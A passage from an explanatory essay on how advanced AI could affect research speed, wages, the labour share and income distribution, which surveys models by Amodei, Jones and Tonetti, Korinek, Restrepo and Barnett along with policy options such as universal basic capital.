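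Amodei expected progress to speed up less than thinking. He argued that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same, and named five things that limit these returns. Experiments and machines can only run so fast, data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, people and their laws slow things down, and nobody can break the laws of physics. But he thought AI could eventually find ways around many of these limits. For biology, he forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration.

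In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei imagined a country of 50 million geniuses that could take ten cognitive actions for every one that people took. By September 2026, he was calling on AI companies to coordinate on slowing down, as Anthropic noted when it published its measures of AI-led research.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue more broadly that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They calculate that AI's cognitive labour is growing upwards of twentyfold a year, more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little. But if AI matched all human researchers one year and then grew twentyfold, total effort would rise from 2 times the human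 level to 21 times within the next year.

Chips alone can't supply that growth. If capacity grew only 3.4-fold, total effort would rise from 2 units to 4.4, so the rest of the growth would have to come from more efficient or more capable models. The argument also depends on research effort leading to discoveries, and some discoveries require waiting.

### When waiting sets the pace

Suppose a fraction w of a project is waiting that nobody can shorten, and AI does the rest s times as fast. The project as a whole then speeds up by this factor, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

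1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a project is 20% waiting and 80% thinking, and AI thinks 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of its original time, so it goes only about 4.8 times as fast.

| Share of waiting | Thinking 10x faster | Thinking 100x faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
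| 80% | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.25x |

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at one company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need computing power.

Suppose that, in a trial of a drug to prevent second heart attacks, designing the trial takes six months, recruiting patients a year, following them three years and analysing the results another six months. AI that thought 100 times as fast as people would cut the year of design and analysis to under four days, but recruiting and following the patients would still take four years.

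A proof involves hardly any waiting of this kind. After the 88 hours of searching, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours rewriting the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If the search alone had been 100 times as fast, the job would have taken about 18 hours instead of 105. But AI also did the rewriting, so faster AI could shorten that as well. Outside mathematicians still had to review the paper, TechSpot reported, and they read at human speed.

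The best reply to the waiting argument is that better thinking can shorten the wait. Amodei argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need a large trial to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. In the heart trial, that might cut recruitment from a year to three months. If researchers also had a blood test that could reliably predict heart attacks six months into treatment, the whole trial would take about nine months, less than a sixth of the original time.

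Choosing better drug candidates would help even if every trial took as long as it does now. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials gets approved. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines. But before a trial can use a blood test to predict heart attacks, someone has to show that the test works, which takes years of following patients. And no AI, however intelligent, can show today that a vaccine still protects people after ten years.

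If a field's research were a single project, fitting a century of progress into a decade would require unavoidable waiting to take up less than 10% of that century. That seems unlikely in medicine, but a field can run many projects at once. With enough patients, doctors and money, a hundred four-year trials could all finish in the same four years. Discoveries that depend on one another are a harder limit, because five such trials in a row take 20 years however many copies of the AI work on them. A century of progress in a decade is therefore much more plausible for mathematics and software than for the study of ageing.

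### The person in the loop

Work done by AI also slows down when people have to approve or check it. Suppose AI drafts a document in five minutes and a person spends 30 minutes checking it. Making the AI ten times as fast would cut the total from 35 minutes to 30.5, while removing the check would cut it to five. As AI gets faster, a company gains less from speeding it up further and more from removing the human check.

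People also can't keep up by reading faster. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 11 minutes to read what Fable 5.1 writes in one. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second. Ordinary researchers are starting to direct more AI work than they could follow in detail. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day in early summer 2026 to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. People can supervise that much work only by reading samples, checking final results or relying on other AI systems to flag problems.

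Checking AI's work is still worth paying for if mistakes cost enough. If AI gets 2% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, a $50 review pays for itself when the average mistake costs more than $5,000, leaving aside the cost of delay. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the average mistake has to cost more than $50,000. Reviewers would then be worth their pay mainly for decisions with serious consequences. OpenAI says its engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment even when they use Ultrafast to diagnose a system while it is failing.

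*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal by Amodei to deliberately delay AI development. Companies would agree not to use a new frontier model for AI research until a set number of days after its training. If the wait were 30 days, and each new model had to help build the next, a company could complete at most about twelve rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast its AI worked.

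## The view that value moves to the tasks AI cannot yet do

If AI could finish a job in minutes but has to wait for a person to do part of it, that person's time becomes very valuable. Many economists therefore expect automation to raise the pay of people who do what machines can't, as long as such tasks remain, and they usually give bank tellers as an example.

### Cash machines and online banking

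Teller employment rose when cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, although people had expected the machines to put tellers out of work. *How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. For total employment to rise despite the drop, the number of branches must have grown by more than 62%. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

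The number of bank tellers in the US peaked in 2008. After that, customers who could bank from home had little reason to visit a branch, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics links the decline in branches to online and mobile banking. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, more than 340,000 teller jobs still exist, but employment has fallen nearly 30% since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects teller employment to fall another 13% between 2025 and 2035.

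Cash machines replaced one of a bank teller's tasks and made the rest of the job cheaper to provide, and customers wanted much more of it. Online banking later replaced most of what people went to a branch for. Someone who became a teller at 22 in 1995 was 35 when growth in teller jobs stopped, so the same technology trend can help and then hurt a worker within half a career.

### The mathematics of scarce tasks

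A simple model shows how large the gains could be. Treat the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary, and let x be the amount of each task that gets done. Total output is then

Y = 1 / ∫(1/x) over all tasks

Scarce tasks dominate this formula, because 1/x is large when x is small. Suppose that workers start out spread evenly, with x equal to 1 everywhere, so that Y is also 1. Machines then take over a share a of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. For those tasks 1/x is zero. The workers crowd into the remaining 1 − a, which raises x there to 1/(1 − a). The integral becomes (1 − a) × (1 − a), so

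Y = 1/(1 − a)²

If machines do half the tasks, only half as many tasks limit output and each has twice as many workers, so output rises fourfold. If machines do nine tenths, output rises a hundredfold. The machines are free, so all the income goes to workers and the average wage rises by the same factor.

Much of this gain depends on people changing what they do:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers move | Output if nobody moves | Workers with no income if nobody moves |
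|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4x | 2x | 50% |
| 90% | 100x | 10x | 90% |
| 99% | 10,000x | 100x | 99% |

The argument fails when a reaches 1, meaning AI can do every task. The formula then gives infinite output, but people have no scarce tasks left to be paid for. Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital, such as computing power and robots, to become the bottleneck then. Automating nearly all tasks therefore has very different effects from automating all of them. 80,000 Hours describes a model by Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s, when AI removes the last human bottlenecks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages in the same model keep rising.

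The formula also assumes that tasks substitute poorly for one another. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ω), where ω is the parameter used earlier for human and machine thinking. In the formula above, σ is one half, so ω is −1. To see what changes when σ is higher, suppose that machines and people each do half the tasks and earn half the income. Suppose the machines then become 100 times as productive, and nobody changes tasks.

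| σ | Output | People's share of income | People's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 99% | 3.9x |
| 2 | 30x | 9% | 5.5x |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5x | 1% | Unchanged |

With perfect substitutes, buyers can use the machines' output in place of anything people make, so scarcity does not make human work more valuable. In the middle row, people's share of income collapses, but their pay rises more than in the top row because the economy has grown so much. A worker has more to fear from a machine that does their own task, when no other task pays as well, than from easy substitution between tasks.

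### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links". Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's example of how much weak links can hold back an economy. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

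In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3, which makes tasks even harder to substitute for one another than in the simple model. Part of their evidence is that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were a good substitute for everything else, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on them as they got cheaper. This is good evidence about computers that could do only a limited set of tasks, but it is weaker evidence about AI because AI may learn to do the tasks that limited the gains from computers.

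On these assumptions, even infinitely productive technology has modest effects. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 20% if σ is 0.3.

These figures are so small partly because the calculation holds everything else still. Displaced workers stay idle, and nobody builds anything to go with the free thinking. Relaxing those two assumptions makes a large difference. Suppose that cognitive work, other work and capital each receive a third of income, with equal numbers of workers in the two kinds of work and σ at one half. When AI makes cognitive work free, the results are:

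| What adjusts | Output | Pay of former cognitive workers | Pay of other workers | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5x | Zero | 2.25x | 2.25x |
| Workers move to other work | 2x | Unchanged | Unchanged | 4x |
| Workers move, and capital grows until its rate of return is back to normal | 4x | 4x | 4x | 4x |

In the second row, twice as many people share the same buildings and equipment. This capital is now the scarcest thing in the economy, so its owners collect the whole gain. Wages rise fourfold, as in the simple model, only when capital catches up. So even if value does move to whatever is scarce, the scarce thing may be a building site or a power station. Epoch AI estimates that automating all remote work would multiply GDP by two to ten, a figure 80,000 Hours cites. That is far above Jones and Tonetti's 20%, though adjustment could account for some of the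 difference, as the bottom row shows.

The faster AI removes the weak links, the sooner the gains arrive. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the historical pattern of American business, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In another, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in this second simulation becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

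The historical rate of automation comes from ChatGPT's judgements of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. When that rate is halved, the main findings about the past largely disappear, so the slower simulation is less reliable than its precise figures suggest.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. But people can accept this constraint and still expect explosive growth. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's model can't settle how soon automation will come, because it bases the speed of automation on the past. Anyone persuaded by the AI Futures Project's dates would expect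 AI to remove the weak links much faster than computers did.

### Which part of the job goes

Anyone can do some of the tasks that machines can't, but in the simple model workers are interchangeable, so these tasks are well paid whoever does them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of this problem by David Autor and Neil Thompson. The study found that when automation removes the inexpert tasks from an occupation, the job needs more expertise and pays more, and that removing the expert tasks lowers both.

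Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the week typing in receipts and the other half working out how tax rules apply to unusual cases. If software takes over the receipts, fewer people can do the work that remains, so the bookkeeper's pay should rise. If software instead takes over the tax questions but can't read a crumpled receipt, almost anyone can do the remaining work. Firms might need just as many people, but they would have far more applicants and could pay less.

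This kind of loss may not show up in employment figures. Korinek and colleagues cite another model, by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, in which technology that standardises tasks lowers wages without lowering employment. Jones and Tonetti add a reason to worry about experts in particular, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If AI follows that pattern, it will often take over the part of a job that needed years of training, leaving people with the less skilled work.

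Checking what AI produces is one expert task that might gain value. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect earnings to shift towards people who can verify AI's work and take responsibility for it. They also see a problem with relying on this, because people learn to check work by doing it as juniors, and AI takes over junior work first.

### Three scenarios for 2030

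Korinek, Jones and colleagues combine several of these forces in a model of the American economy, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. The model divides workers into two groups. The first, cognitive occupations, makes up 62% of employment and covers management, professional, sales and office jobs. The second includes builders, drivers and care assistants. In the model, AI affects only the first group, and displaced workers have to look for jobs mainly in the second. Korinek and colleagues set σ at one half and compare three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

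| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's cognitive work done by or with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share, from 60% before | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
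| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice, because it adds only ten months' worth of ordinary growth over about four years. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in the best year of the 1990s, and cognitive employment falls by 3.9%. Labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. When the researchers fed the public's answers from Anthropic's August survey into the model, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario.

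In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and value does move to the tasks AI can't do, but the gains go to people in other jobs. Wages rise by a third for electricians and care assistants, while office workers who keep their jobs earn slightly less than in 2026. The remaining parts of office work don't become highly valuable, mainly because the scenario assumes that AI replaces workers in 90% of its uses and creates no new tasks for them. The scenario shows what would follow from those two assumptions but gives no evidence that they are right.

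Total labour income ends up only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income ends up 81% higher. This resembles the second row of the earlier table, where capital didn't grow. The result is very sensitive to how quickly companies can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI if capital responds weakly and 30% higher if it responds without limit. Under the paper's main assumption, which lies between the two, the average wage is 10% higher.

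The split between cognitive and other jobs is also crude. Nurses and teachers count as cognitive, although much of their work needs a person in the room. The model also omits effects that could make the extreme case worse, such as further job losses when unemployed people spend less.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, but Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing.

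### Whether workers can move fast enough

The average wage can rise while millions of people become worse off. Korinek and colleagues calculate that total pay in cognitive occupations would fall by 31% in the extreme scenario. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore those workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology, and people who lost work to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

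The other remedy is to move to work that has gained value, but few people do this even in normal times. Between 2010 and 2019, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations. The share was 28% for sales and office workers and 10% for managers and professionals, who had the most training to lose.

Whether cognitive workers then lose pay or jobs depends on how far employers cut wages. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario could fall freely, they would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages barely adjusted, those still in work would keep their pay and 24% would be unemployed. The model understates the losses of people who switch occupations, because it assumes they earn the new occupation's full wage at once. Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers lost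 10% to 20% of their pay when they found new jobs, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation.

Speed is the biggest difference from earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American business each year. At that rate, automating half of them takes 41 years, about the length of a working life, so much of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire and young people choose different jobs. The extreme scenario implies roughly 8.6% a year from mid-2026, although it measures tasks differently. Half would then be automated in eight years, and many people would have to change occupation in mid-career, some more than once.

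An office worker who spent four of those years training as an electrician would be safe in this model, but only because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics. They stop at 2030 mainly because they leave it out.

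## The view that human work keeps a wage but stops driving the economy

Scarcity can support people's wages only while some necessary tasks still need a person. If AI and robots could do everything the economy needs, people might still have paid work, but their pay would depend on the cost of using a machine instead.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, concludes that people would keep earning wages, and that their total wages could be higher than in a world without AI. But nearly all the income of a growing economy would go to the owners of computing power.

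### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough compute. He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Under these assumptions, a task might still need so much compute that it is cheaper to leave it to a person.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if the economy can keep growing only if there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow forever with a fixed amount of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics, though he notes that the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

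In the long run, AI does at least part of every bottleneck task, so only supplementary work could remain entirely human. Suppose AI ran all the factories while people made all the deliveries. Factory output would keep doubling, but the number of deliveries would stay the same, so goods would pile up in warehouses. An extra delivery would become more and more valuable until it was worth moving some compute from factories to deliveries. People could go on making deliveries alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on them.

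### The price of a worker in compute

Once AI does part of every bottleneck task, employers can replace a worker with a certain amount of compute. Call that amount α (alpha), and let A be the output that one more unit of compute adds to the economy. The worker's wage is then

wage = A × α

If the worker quit, replacing them would take α units of compute from other uses and reduce output by A × α, so an employer would pay up to that much to keep them. People who can do several tasks earn most in the one that needs the most compute to automate. In supplementary work that AI leaves alone, wages are lower than A × α, because otherwise automating the work would be profitable.

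In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all H workers are alike, an economy with Q units of compute produces

Y = A × (Q + αH)

People and machines now simply add to each other's output. Before, a better machine could make a worker more productive, but in this formula more compute adds output without raising anyone's wage. The labour share is

αH / (Q + αH)

which tends to zero as Q grows.

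To put numbers on this, assume that replacing a worker takes 10^16 operations a second, the lower end of a range that Restrepo cites for the human brain. With 3.5 billion workers, αH is 3.5 × 10^25. Restrepo puts the world's compute at 10^21 operations a second, citing an estimate for early 2023. If compute grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI capacity, it would reach about 2.1 × 10^26 in 2033, and the labour share would be

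3.5 × 10^25 / (2.1 × 10^26 + 3.5 × 10^25) ≈ 14%

By 2038, workers' share of total income would be about 0.04%. Workers would earn as much as in 2033, as long as a unit of compute still added the same amount to output. But the combined income of compute owners would rise from six times that of all workers in 2033 to about 2,700 times in 2038.

The timing depends much more on how fast compute grows than on how much compute a worker is worth:

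| Compute needed to replace a worker (operations a second) | Growth of compute | Labour share falls below 50% | Labour share falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10^13 | 3.4-fold a year | 2027 | 2031 |
| 10^16 | 3.4-fold a year | 2031 | 2035 |
| 10^18 | 3.4-fold a year | 2035 | 2039 |
| 5.4 × 10^13 | Doubles every two years | 2038 | 2051 |
| 10^16 | Doubles every two years | 2053 | 2066 |
| 10^18 | Doubles every two years | 2066 | 2079 |

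The lowest value matches one copy of a leading model in the earlier estimate of how many copies could run at once. These years are not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that AI can already do all bottleneck work. But with fast growth, a hundredfold error in the value of a worker moves the date by only about four years.

Better algorithms would not necessarily lower wages in this model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If every task needed 13 times less compute, α would fall 13-fold, but each unit of compute would produce 13 times as much, so the wage, A × α, would stay the same. A worker's wage would fall if the compute needed for their own task fell faster than the compute needed for other tasks.

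### Why total wages need not fall

Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as everyone used to. If the economy has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output, they would produce 1% of what all workers once produced. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving there would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. The argument applies only to workers as a group, so an individual whose skill becomes cheap to automate can still earn less than before.

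Restrepo's conclusion that workers will benefit also has a very low baseline. He compares the future with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already earn more because they use computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore think it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would make workers better off.

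Wages could also drop suddenly during the transition. If a shortage of compute limits automation, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly as compute grows. But if compute is plentiful and AI lacks only the right algorithms, a breakthrough can automate the last task that only a particular group of workers could do. Their wage then falls at once to the cost of replacing them with compute.

### A collapse from today's wages

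Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Restrepo. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that AI automates the simplest first. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. If it has a limit, perhaps because the human brain has finite computing power, AI eventually automates them all and wages collapse.

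They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What AI automates | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
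| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people, because workers crowd into those tasks. Eventually there are too many workers for those tasks, so some have to go back to work that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for its owner. This happens when AI can do half of all tasks if there are equal amounts of capital and labour, or 91% if there is ten times as much capital as labour. In Korinek and Suh's example of the second case, wages grow rapidly until AI can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe from a later fall.

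With Korinek and Suh's simulation settings, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.40 to 0.50. But it would also be 0.50 in their model if nothing had ever been automated, so their model and Restrepo's roughly agree about where wages end up. Restrepo's workers are no worse off than people in an economy without compute. Korinek and Suh start from a wage that partial automation has already raised, and their workers lose that extra pay. That starting point is more relevant to someone working in 2026.

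A wage collapse need not be permanent. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also automates research, technology improves fast enough to raise wages again. In the version of Restrepo's model with automated science, better technology also raises what a worker produces, although labour's share of income still tends to zero.

Slowing automation would also protect wages. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible in the baseline scenario would start slowing automation after 14 years. Wages would then keep rising, but society would give up a growing share of the output it could have had, eventually almost all of it.

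### Land, energy and subsistence

Restrepo's argument about the zone without AI fails if people need something scarce that AI also uses. Workers in the zone would need land and raw materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but expects the harm to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks these limits will probably matter a great deal in the long run. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour L, capital K and land W, and T stands for the level of technology:

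Y = T × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

The wage is the extra output from one more worker:

wage = a × T × L^(a − 1) × K^b × W^c

If AI can replace workers completely, deploying more AI has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000. If nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls by only half, and technology twice as productive would make up the loss.

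Barnett thinks AI could multiply faster than railways and factories, so a shortage of ordinary capital might push wages down first. Better technology could offset this pressure for many years, but not forever. He calculates that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When technology stops improving, land and energy become the limit.

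Before the Industrial Revolution, the lower limit on wages was subsistence, the level needed to keep a worker alive. If wages fell below it, people starved and labour became scarcer, so wages rose again. But AI systems would keep working when people could no longer afford food. The lower limit would then be the cost of running the AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The case for the later date is stronger, because he expects technology to keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. Korinek and Suh found a similar danger when they added to their model a fixed resource that earned 10% of income. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and human labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though some tasks could always be done only by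 people.

Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. If c in Barnett's formula were 0.05 and b were 0.35, 1,000-fold growth in labour and capital would lower wages by 29% instead of by half. But the formula keeps the resource share fixed. If the AI economy couldn't easily do with less land or energy, that share would rise as they became scarcer, and wages would fall further.

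### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply that people will always have something to trade because of comparative advantage, which means that even someone worse than AI at everything is less bad at some things than at others. The economics writer Noah Smith defends this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he republished in 2026.

In Smith's example, an AI using one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. However good AI gets, people can do the work that isn't worth using compute for.

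But the doctor's pay depends on compute staying scarce. Suppose compute became so plentiful that the best alternative use of that unit was worth only $100. AI would then see the patients for about $100 an hour. If five hours with the human doctor were as good as one with the AI, the human could charge at most $20 an hour.

Smith answers that a richer society would want more from AI, so the value of compute would keep rising. In Restrepo's model, however, the value of an extra unit of compute falls as compute becomes plentiful, then settles at a level above zero. If the model is correct, Smith is right that human work will always earn a wage, but wrong to expect that wage to keep rising.

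Even a steady wage might not be enough to live on. Suppose the land that grows one person's food could instead hold computers that earn $50,000 a year. That person's food would then cost at least $50,000 a year, and someone earning $20,000 couldn't afford it, although they would still have a comparative advantage in something. Barnett makes the same general point, and a 2026 forum post, *Why I'm worried about job loss*, adds that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

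Smith accepts this limit. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed because people found better uses for the land and effort that horses needed. He thinks people are safe if the scarce resource for AI is one that people don't need, such as chips. If it is energy or land, which people also need, he thinks governments would have to restrict how much data centres can use. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect that people could find some work, but not to expect that the work would pay enough to live on.

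### If some necessary work stays human

All these results change if AI can't do some essential task. Catalini and colleagues expect people to go on checking AI's work and argue, against Restrepo, that the economy would suffer without them. They expect that if companies used more and more AI without enough checking, some of the apparent output would be worthless or harmful. Restrepo's first assumption rules this out, because it implies that AI could do the checking too. The two sides therefore disagree about what AI will be able to do, and economic theory alone can't settle that.

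*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to essential physical tasks. It shows that people can remain necessary even with unlimited compute if at least one of those tasks can't be automated with any amount of it. If compute stops growing, people can also keep doing a task that AI could do, as long as automating it would take a very large amount of compute.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite a computer vision study that estimated people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks machines could already do, even if automation costs halved every year. The 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI measured is much faster, but it concerns mathematics, science and games of skill,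 not the cost of installing cameras and software in a workplace.

### Skills, ownership and transfers

If AI can do everything necessary, the pay for a skill depends on how much compute it takes to replace that skill, regardless of how long people take to learn it. If Moravec's paradox holds, skills that require expert training could therefore pay little, while abilities that almost everyone has might pay more.

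In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in how complex a task they can handle. Once AI can do everything a worker can, that worker earns the same as everyone else AI can replace, however advanced their skills. The workers who can still do tasks too complex for AI earn more and more, but there are fewer and fewer of them. If AI makes workers' training worthless, those with the most training lose the most. Speed could still affect wages, because someone who works twice as fast replaces twice as much compute.

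People's income would then depend far more on what they own than on what they can do. Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income that goes to physical capital, such as computers and robots, to approach 100%. AI software's share might rise at first but would eventually approach zero, because software is easy to copy and hardware isn't. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues report that in the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A shift of income from wages to capital would therefore increase inequality even if nobody's wage fell.

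Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are optimistic in *Life after work* because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. Their argument works for people who own shares, but people who live on their wages would need transfers.

Those transfers could be affordable. If national income rose from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fell from 60 to 50, a 10% tax on the 950 of non-wage income would raise 95, more than nine times the lost wages. However, Korinek points out in a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that today's tax system depends on people having labour income to tax.

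Growiec and colleagues compare several ways to share the gains, assuming that people keep control of AI:

| Policy | How it works | Long-run effect once AI does all essential work |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives a stake in capital | Makes both ownership and income more equal |
| Capital tax with a universal basic income | The state taxes capital and pays everyone the same amount | Makes income more equal but leaves ownership concentrated |
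| Compute and robot permits | Companies buy permits from the state, which shares out the revenue | Similar to a capital tax, but harder to evade |
| Tax on consumption, land or energy | The state pays out the revenue as a basic income | Makes income more equal, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Token tax | The state taxes the use of AI models and pays out the revenue | Almost none |

A token tax might work well at first, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, but it would lose its effect as software's share of income shrank. A basic income has to be linked to income from capital, since a fixed payment would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. Stakes in capital would grow automatically, but people would have to be barred from selling them, or ownership would become concentrated again.

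Growiec and colleagues suspect that universal basic capital would last better than a tax, because the owners of capital would have good reason to evade the tax and lobby for smaller payments. Either policy would work better with international coordination, since owners can move capital abroad. In countries with few data centres or AI companies, much of the income from automating workers could go to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales within a country, so that moving its headquarters or computers elsewhere would not reduce what it owed.

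## The view that some work is wanted because a person does it

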